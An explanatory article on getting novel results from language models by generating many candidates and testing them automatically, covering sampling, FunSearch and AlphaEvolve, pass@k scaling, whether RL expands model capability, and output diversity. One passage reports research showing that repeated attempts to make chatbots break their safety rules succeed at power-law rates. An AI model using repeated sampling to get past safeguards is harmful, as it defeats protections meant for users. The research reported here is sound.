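# Producing Novel Work with Language Models by Generating and Testing

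## The basic loop and the meanings of "novel"

Generate-and-test is a method for getting new work out of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model proposes many programs, mathematical constructions or texts, and a second, ordinary program checks each one and discards most of them. In more elaborate versions, the best candidates go back into the model's instructions as material to improve on, and the cycle runs thousands of times. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for running this loop on computer programs. The system found an arrangement of 593 equal balls in eleven-dimensional space that all touch one central ball without overlapping, which is more than anyone had fitted before.

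### From sampling to a loop

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. If "four" has a probability of 70% and "sixteen" has 2%, a single answer will most likely continue with "four". Among 200 answers, though, about 4 should continue with "sixteen", and the rest of each of those answers will build on that word.

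A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so the answer should never change, but it sometimes does. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many users' requests the server processes together. When the team rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were the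 same. This variation matters little for generate-and-test, because the deliberate randomness supplies far more variety than rounding does.

An output that goes to the test is a *candidate*. The model together with its prompt is the *generator*. The *acceptance test* is an automated procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate or gives it a *score*, a number for ranking it against others. An *archive* stores earlier candidates with their scores. The whole loop then fits in five lines:

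```
1  candidates = model(task, examples)              # propose
2  scores     = test(candidates)                   # test
3  archive    = archive + valid candidates, scores # keep
4  examples   = best candidates in archive         # show the best
5  go to line 1                                    # repeat
```

Without line 4 the model gets the same prompt every time, which is *independent sampling*. With line 4 the loop is an *evolutionary search*.

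A toy task shows the mechanism. The model has to write the shortest expression in the programming language Python that is true for leap years and false for all others. (Every fourth year is a leap year, except the centuries, except every fourth century.) The test runs each expression on the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, one full cycle of the calendar, and counts the years it gets right. Between equal counts the shorter expression wins. An invented run might go like this, with `%` standing for the remainder after division:

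| Round | Candidate | Years right | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `y%4=0` | does not run | 5 |
| 1 | `y%4==0` | 397 | 6 |
| 2 | `y%4==0 and y%100!=0` | 399 | 19 |
| 3 | `y%4==0 and y%100!=0 or y%400==0` | 400 | 31 |
| 40 | `y%(16 if y%25==0 else 4)==0` | 400 | 27 |

The test discards the first candidate because a missing equals sign makes it invalid Python. The second is wrong for 1700, 1800 and 1900. It goes into the next prompt as an example, and the model adds a condition that mends those three years and breaks 2000. By round 3 every year is right and only length is left to improve. The last expression works because a multiple of 25 is a leap year exactly when 16 divides it too, but the test needs no such explanation. It only counts. (Any current model would write the round 3 expression at the first attempt, so nobody needs a loop for this one.)

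The choice of test years matters. A test that covered only 1901 to 2099 would give `y%4==0` a perfect score, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is a leap year. A *false acceptance* is a candidate that passes the test but lacks the quality the test is meant to check.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

The loop is useful only if checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, picked problems that are "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". Their main one is to find the largest possible cap set. For lists of eight entries, each 0, 1 or 2, a cap set is a collection in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, counting 3 and 6 as zero. The researchers put the number of possibilities at around 3 to the power 1,600,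 which has 764 digits, so a program can't try them all. To check a proposed set of 512 lists, a program takes each pair, works out the one list that would complete a zero sum, and checks whether it is in the set. A laptop can process all 130,816 pairs in well under a second.

That check shows whether the set is valid and whether it beats the record, but not whether a still larger set exists, which nobody knows for eight entries. The asymmetry may hold for one question about an object but not for a related question about the same object.

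In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples of how the effort of solving a problem compares with the effort of checking the answer. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder: anyone can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei's claim that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly is less convincing, because a layperson can see only that the pages load, and will not notice that the site leaks passwords or collapses under a million users. Wei also points out that preparation can create an asymmetry. Reading someone's code to see if it is correct is slow, but a good set of test cases makes the check fast for every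 later program.

For a machine to apply a criterion thousands of times, the criterion must be narrow and measurable. A narrow criterion concerns one stated property of one kind of object, so that two people who apply it will agree. A measurable criterion is one that a program can compute quickly from the candidate, preferably as a number and not just a yes or no. A number distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, as the leap-year test did.

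"Find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1" qualifies. The candidate is a list of positions and angles, and a program checks that nothing overlaps and then computes the side of the outer hexagon. "Find a diet that is good for people" does not qualify, because it doesn't specify which people or good in what respect, and no program can compute the answer from a menu. A computer can immediately score answers to "find the cheapest basket of foods that supplies these amounts of these nutrients", but that is a different question, and its answer may be a bad diet.

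The work needed to find such a criterion seems to vary enormously. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed at most a few hours to set one up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the same system, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it toward valid solutions. The difference is probably because the literature already had a number to beat for many of the 67 problems. When nobody has written down such a number, finding the criterion can be most of the research.

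### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its best-known general form in 1960. He proposed that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*, in which people try out ideas without knowing beforehand which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. Others had proposed similar accounts earlier, including the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who published his in 1855, before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's claim that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements". The book also concedes that if a step beyond present knowledge is blind by definition, the theory cannot be false and so explains rather little, though it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute.

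The word "blind" caused confusion from the start. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) writes that Campbell never required the variations to be random. Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender, admits that he wrongly equated blindness with randomness for years. Campbell later tried "unjustified" as a replacement, but it was not widely adopted. The distinction matters for language models because their proposals are far from random, since training on an enormous body of human text shapes every one. The proposals are blind only to the extent that this training leaves open which of them will pass the test, and on an easy task they may be hardly blind at all.

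Early AI research turned the pattern into working software. *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, describes a program from the late 1960s that worked out the structure of organic molecules from a chemical formula and a mass spectrum, which lists the masses of the fragments an instrument breaks the molecule into. One part of the program generated possible structures, another predicted the spectrum each would give, and a third scored the prediction against the real spectrum. The generator could systematically list every structure without repetition because chemists had a complete description of what counts as a structure. Most of the skill lay in deciding which structures not to generate. In the worked example, 698 stable structures fit the formula of a compound with eight carbon atoms. Rules that the researchers had learned from chemists cut these to three before any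 scoring, and the first of the three was correct.

Genetic programming replaced enumeration with a population of computer programs. It changes them at random, scores the results and breeds from the best. Its weakness is that a random change to a working program nearly always breaks it. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested random mutation on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and tried to repair them all in a single step. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each added bug, and with five it failed in all 100,000 trials. A small language model trained on human programmers' code edits could repair all five at once. The experiment isolates what the model contributes, which is the ability to make several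 changes that fit together, although repairing a familiar function isn't invention.

Lehman and colleagues then put the model inside an evolutionary loop and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the model's training. The language model had thus become the source of variation by 2022. In December 2023, FunSearch, a system built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, produced a result that mathematicians outside the field had reason to care about. FunSearch evolved short programs that build cap sets, drew on the order of a million samples from a model, and found a set of 512 lists in the eight-entry problem, larger than any known before.

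### Three meanings of "novel"

The acceptance test checks, within its limits, whether an output is good. Novelty is a separate question, and people use "novel" for at least three properties. An output can have one without the others. It is *new to the literature* if no earlier human publication contains it, as far as a search can show. It is *rare for the model* if the same model seldom produces it when asked again in the same way. It is *non-obvious* if existing knowledge would not have led an expert to expect it to work.

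*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies Campbell's theory to language models and shows how one might measure the last two. The researchers had models write 112 proposals for each scientific task under each set of conditions, then used a language model to group proposals that express the same idea. A proposal in a small group counts as rare, which they say is not the same as being novel relative to the scientific literature. To measure non-obviousness, they had another language model judge how much evidence existed beforehand that the idea would work. They multiplied both measures by tested usefulness to get one creativity score. The non-obviousness measure is less reliable because it depends on a model's opinion of what an expert would have expected, although the researchers had human experts check such judgments.

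If a result beats the best known one, that is good evidence that it is new to the literature. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that such a result cannot have come straight out of the model's training data, which seems right. But the result may still be obvious to an expert. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that human experts could likely have matched some of their improvements with more traditional computational or theoretical methods. One of their test problems asks for the best constant in a certain inequality, and the most economical way to beat the published value was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars. The resulting constant was new to the literature, but a specialist would hardly have been surprised that more searching improved it. The old value may have stood mainly because nobody had searched a little longer.

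The philosopher Margaret Boden made a related distinction for human beings. In her essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), an idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. A programmer who discovers the leap-year trick with 25 and 16 unaided is P-creative, though other programmers have used it for years. An H-creative idea must be new to the literature, and also surprising and valuable. P-creativity has no exact counterpart in a language model. The closest would be an idea absent from the model's training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Rarity in the model's output is poor evidence of that absence, because a model may almost never produce the leap-year trick even if its training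 data contain a dozen copies.

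## How many tries a rare success takes

A model that almost never produces a certain idea may produce it once in 10,000 answers, and an automated loop can ask 10,000 times. Whether that is worth doing depends on p, the chance that one candidate passes the test. In independent sampling, p is the same for every try because the model and the prompt don't change. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, so k candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

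The average number of tries up to the first success, E, follows from a short argument. The first try always costs one, and with probability 1 − p the search is then back where it started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The average cost of an accepted output is the price of one try, including the test, divided by p. At one cent per try:

| Chance per try | Average tries | Chance of success within that many | Tries for a 95% chance | Average cost |
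|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 29 | $0.10 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 299 | $1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% | 29,956 | $100 |

Anyone who makes exactly the average number of tries needed for a success will still fail more than a third of the time. Past failures don't shorten the wait, so after 10,000 misses at a 0.01% success rate, the average wait is still another 10,000 tries. The table's figures also hold only if whatever passes the test is right.

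One cent per attempt is a round figure. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models repair faults in real software projects. Each attempt cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those 2024 prices, a 1-in-10,000 success would cost $72 with DeepSeek and $1,700 with Claude. DeepSeek also repaired more faults for less money in their comparison, fixing 29.62% for a total of $10.80 with five attempts per fault, while Claude fixed 26.70% for $51 with one attempt per fault.

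### Why coverage grows slowly

The formula applies to a single problem. For a set of problems, the relevant measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Most papers write this as pass@k. Suppose half the problems in a set have a 10% chance of being solved on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average chance is about 5%, and a single problem with a 5% chance would almost certainly be solved within 100 tries. Yet coverage after 100 tries per problem is only about 50%, because nearly all the easy problems have been solved but almost none of the hard ones. Another 900 tries per problem raise coverage to about 55%.

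Problems in a real set differ in p, the chance that one try solves them. The Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient way to describe this spread. It is a curve between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). When a is small, many problems have p near zero. The unsolved share after k tries is the average of (1 − p)^k over this curve, and for large k it is close to a constant times k^(−a). This is because the problems left after k tries are roughly those with p below 1/k, and the area under that part of the curve shrinks as k^(−a). With a = 0.25 and b = 1, one try solves 20% of the problems, 100 tries solve 71% and 10,000 solve 91%. At this value of a, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many tries.

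Brown and colleagues measured this growth on five sets of tasks: school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), formal proofs, competitive programming and the software faults. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four sets, and DeepSeek's model made 250 at each fault. Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On the software faults it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. On GSM8K the larger Llama model matched the answer key at least once on every problem except one, for which the key was wrong.

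Small models gained the most. On MATH, Pythia-160M's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 0.27% with one try to 57% with 10,000, although some of that gain is probably lucky guessing, since only the final answer counted. On competitive programming, none of the eight Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 tries per problem. Coverage is also useful only if someone can identify the correct candidate. Between 100 and 10,000 tries on MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the usual ways of choosing an answer without a reliable test, such as taking the most common one, improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

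The curves were puzzling because the chance that every try fails on a single problem shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each further try, yet over whole problem sets the researchers often found the much slower decline of a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined the Pythia data and confirmed that the failure rate on each MATH problem falls exponentially. They then proved that the failure rate over the whole set follows a power law k^(−a) in the number of tries k if the density of p, the chance that one try succeeds, behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. The Beta distribution is one example.

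In data on repeated attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules, success against most models followed a power law, but success against Llama 3 8B rose faster. This fits the explanation, because every harmful request in the set had succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of tries, so there were no near-impossible requests to slow the curve. A team can also fit the distribution of p from a modest number of tries and use it to compute the success rate for a much larger number. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of extending the measured curve.

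### Keeping each improvement

So far we have assumed that each candidate succeeds or fails as a whole. Now suppose that a record-breaking program needs ten improvements, and that the model has a 1% chance of making the next one on any given try. If the archive keeps each improvement and the next prompt builds on it, each takes about 100 tries and all ten take about 1,000, usually between roughly 700 and 1,300. At one cent per try, that costs about $10. If all ten must appear at once in a single candidate, the chance is 0.01^10, so the average number of tries is 10^20 and the cost is a billion billion dollars.

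The second number makes independent sampling look somewhat worse than it is, because it is calculated as if the ten improvements were unrelated. An answer that contains one of them is probably more likely than average to contain another. But the two numbers differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so correcting for this is unlikely to close the gap.

The saving depends on partial progress raising the score, as it does in the leap-year test, where a better expression gets more years right. If the score rose only when two improvements appeared together, each pair would take 10,000 tries and the whole program 50,000. If it rose only when all ten were in place, the archive would have nothing to keep and the count would return to 10^20. The saving also depends on one improvement not making the next less likely. A search that always builds on its best candidate can get stuck with one that no single change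 improves, which is a reason to develop several lines of candidates at once. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) supports this, finding that neither one broad round of sampling nor refinement of a single candidate made the best use of a fixed budget.

### Whether the model could already do it

The model could already produce each of the ten improvements, with a 1% chance per try. Critics can therefore object that such methods only bring out what was already in the model. Researchers have debated this mainly in the context of reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training behind "reasoning" models. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, an automated test marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. This is generate-and-test with the results stored in the model instead of an archive.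 The model before RL is called the base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the sceptics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same large number of tries. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, RL raised the share of unseen maths problems solved at the first try from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the AIME, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find correct answers it could already reach, but adds no new ones and loses a few. The evidence for the loss is weaker, because when they compared six training algorithms, the share solved within 256 tries stayed between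 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's figure.

Some of the newest evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one try but lowered it by 3.4 points with 64 tries.

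Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RL models with their starting models, using eight answers per problem. Where the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished within it. The share of problems that only the RL model solved exceeded the share that only the starting model solved by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang then rechecked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, by sampling again or reading the solutions, and only 3.5% of these wins held up.

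Results like these occur because RL learns by comparing the attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this effect in tiny models they trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games, so they knew how often each move occurred. In these puzzles a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try the other tool, such as a hammer. When that switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the games, RL failed to teach it in all 90 runs and made it even rarer.

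But with four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The researchers could predict such outcomes from the expected number of groups with at least one success. A group of N attempts, each with probability p of success, contributes 1 − (1 − p)^N to that number, the same formula as for repeated sampling. A run had even odds of learning the switch at about 35 successful groups. Large models will have a different threshold, since it changed with the training recipe even in these experiments, but RL should still stay within the base model's repertoire when successes are too rare for the amount of training.

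Partial credit is another way past the barrier. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots. Their 4-billion-parameter base model solved none of the problems in 128 tries each, and RL with pass/fail rewards didn't help. Rewarding the share of test cases passed led to some improvement, but progress stalled while hardly any programs were fully correct. The team then switched back to pass/fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The partial credit had apparently raised p just enough for some programs to pass every test and earn a reward.

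In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could see what the new solutions consisted of. They trained a model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. On the harder levels, the step-by-step solution doesn't fit into the 256 tokens allowed, so the model has to merge steps. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, while the RL-trained model could solve such problems within 16 tries.

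These problems are hard because of the length limit, and with more room the base model might have solved some of them without merging steps. Still, the merged steps are valid moves that never appeared as single steps in its training data. RL found them reliably only when the earlier training had shown reductions in long chains, and a similar number of more scattered reductions was not enough.

Gains also appear in less artificial settings. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that turns descriptions of programs into formal specifications. With 256 tries, it solved 96.3% of the problems after RL and 85.7% before. The RL version solved 33 problems that the earlier version didn't, and missed 1 that the earlier version solved. The gap was still narrowing, though, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256. Yue and colleagues had suggested that the pattern they found might not hold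 for models trained over many rounds of interaction with an environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models trained this way did stay ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the broadest improvement. Their method raised scores at 256 tries by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered them by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a problem in all 256 tries, and the new versions solved 226 of these. But a stronger teacher model had supplied worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability, and Yue and colleagues had already accepted that a teacher can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The figures also imply that the new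 versions failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved.

### What a run of failures proves

Much of this dispute rests on statements that a base model "never" solved a problem. A run of failures puts an upper limit on p, the chance of success per try, but can't show that p is zero. After n failures in a row, p could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of n failures in a row. So 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of 2.3% per try, and 1,024 failures with 0.3%. Pooling problems gives a tighter limit on their average success rate. The 32 hardest problems in the rewriting game had 1,024 failures each, which puts their average below about 1 in 11,000.

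The chance of success is almost never exactly zero, since a language model gives some probability to practically every string of tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce the right solution given an astronomical number of tries. Sampling software can make the chance exactly zero, however. They used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, and an answer that needs one of those tokens will never appear, no matter how many tries are made. That limit comes from the setting, so it is weak evidence about the model.

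Successes can also mislead. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many tries will produce accidental hits when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to any given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one sound derivation for five of the six hardest AIME problems they could judge, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation for most of their result.

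Whether the base model could already produce a result therefore depends on the number of tries and on the prompt. These experiments use a fixed prompt, but an evolutionary search keeps changing it. The finished program with ten improvements has a chance of 10^−20 under the original prompt, so no sampling experiment would find it, and a sceptic would have to class it as beyond the base model. The search reaches it in about 1,000 tries because it needs only one improvement at a time, and the same model finds each one about once in a hundred tries.

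## Keeping the proposals different from one another

A thousand samples may contain only a few distinct ideas. When a user asks the open model Qwen3 for a random weekday, it picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. Repetition makes a generate-and-test loop less efficient, because a duplicate takes as much work to produce and test as a new idea, and it fails any test the original failed.

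Instruction-tuned language models can often state the right probabilities for a random choice, such as one in seven for each day of the week, and still not follow them when choosing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines this gap. In one prompt meant to close it, the researchers tell the model that it produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

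### Why the samples look alike

Proposals resemble one another partly because of the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this favours familiar text because people prefer it. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. Typical text may also be clearer, so some of this preference could be deserved.

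Zhang, Yu and colleagues then worked out how raters' preference for typical answers affects training. They write the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the strength of that preference. Training maximises this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The known solution multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β), so among equally good answers the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1, and likely answers gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones.

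Suppose a base model knows five equally good jokes about coffee, and γ is 3:

| Joke | Base model | After training | Average tries to get it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 67% | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| B | 30% | 28% | 3.3 and 3.5 |
| C | 15% | 3.5% | 6.7 and 28 |
| D | 10% | 1.0% | 10 and 96 |
| E | 5% | 0.13% | 20 and 764 |

Nothing has made joke E worse, but a loop that needs it must now wait 38 times as long.

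Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After the preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all meant the same thing, though that is not a fault when a question has one right answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a different result, in which variety fell further at every stage after the base model. The narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied on some datasets.

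The other cause is the prompt, which is the same for every sample. Xu and colleagues, whose creativity score appeared earlier, model its effect with a formula. Each idea has a number a for how strongly the task description suggests it, and its probability is proportional to e^(λa), where λ grows with the amount of information in the prompt. If two ideas differ by 1 in a, the more obvious one gets 73% of the samples at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 4. In this model, a detailed prompt pulls all samples toward the same idea. The formula illustrates this effect but doesn't prove it, because Xu and colleagues assume that λ grows with information. The effect makes the best of a fixed number of proposals worse only if the most useful ideas are the ones the description suggests least. On a routine task, the most useful ideas are more likely to be the ones it suggests most.

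### How much sameness there is

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models 1,100 questions with many acceptable answers, ten times each at temperature 1. They counted two answers as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and trained a classifier to judge this, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Asked five times for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. The researchers' answers to 100 of the questions were also more varied than those of most models, even though all eight were colleagues at one university.

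Smaller models gave more varied answers. The smallest Llama model in the test gave 6.74 different answers out of ten, against 3.20 for the largest. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on a measure combining variety and quality, so many of its different answers were poor. Poor answers are less of a problem in a loop whose test takes little effort to run than when a person has to read them.

Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and scored the similarity between answers, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of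 Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

These similarity scores are hard to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the original data and found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but much less than their comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggested. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

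Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model note what each compared time to. Each response could contain several comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A sculptor and a pickpocket were the next most common, followed by a weaver at 13.6%. Another 23 comparisons were very rare. Responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. People have also favoured the river since Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how often they would choose it.

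One dominant idea with a long tail of rarer ones suits generate-and-test better than only two ideas, because more samples will eventually reach the tail. But the tail depended on whether the models offered several metaphors or only one. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several. Among responses that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%.

### Remedies that change the sampling or the prompt

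One way to seek more varied proposals is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities that training has sharpened. This affects every token, so it makes nonsense more likely along with unusual ideas. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that a higher temperature is only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly to incoherence. Min-p sampling is meant to limit the nonsense by dropping tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues used it with a temperature of 2, and 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety.

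Asking a model to be original helps only a little. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried instructing models to give each user a novel answer and, separately, rewording the question for every sample, but both barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success by addressing the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The responses' embeddings were much more spread out, and the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which would be 3 for three equally common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that chance could explain, so much of the new variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

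Another approach is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They argue that a sharpened model still gives its most typical response, but that the most typical response to this request is a varied list. When they asked for US states directly, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the method's outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

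One can also ask the model only for answers whose stated probability is below 10%, and lowering that limit increases the variety further. Very long lists reduce quality, so the researchers split the answers across several calls. They report that the method also beats plain lists without probabilities. Still, some of the gain must come from the list itself. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the most varied answers when they asked for all of them in one prompt instead of one or two at a time.

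People with access to a model's weights can undo some of the training directly. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some layers of a chatbot with the corresponding layers of its base model. This recovers variety and can be combined with verbalized sampling.

The most effective way to increase variety in *NoveltyBench* was to keep all earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a different one. With this method, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers over eight answers. An archive can also maintain variety in an evolutionary search if it keeps some candidates because they differ from the others, not only because they score well. An archive that supplies only the top scorers could reduce variety, because every new sample would start from the same few examples. The experiment covered only eight answers, so it doesn't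 show how well keeping earlier answers in the conversation works for thousands of candidates, which won't all fit into one prompt.

### Mixing models

If different models tend to produce different ideas, combining their answers should give a wider range. Liu and colleagues tested this with 18 open models. Their measure adds up the quality of all the different answers in a set of 50 and divides by the highest possible total. On requests from real chatbot users, the best single model scored 23.8%. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised the score to 25.6%, but on a smaller set of hand-picked requests this mix did slightly worse than the best model alone. Choosing the best model separately for each request gave 33.0%, but this requires knowing the results in advance. A program they trained to predict the best model for each request reached 26.3%.

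So pooling models adds little by itself, which fits the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues found. However, a loop needs only one exceptional candidate rather than a good set of answers.

In their work with AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues noticed that runs using only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones as well. Their explanation is that different models may produce very different approaches. A weaker model's ideas are worse on average, but they add variance.

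The variance of candidates' scores can matter more than their average. Suppose a strong model's candidates score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and a cheap model's score 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the strong model exceeds 90 about once in 32,000 tries and the cheap one about once in 740. Given equal numbers of tries, the cheap model would probably exceed 90 first, even though it loses most direct comparisons.

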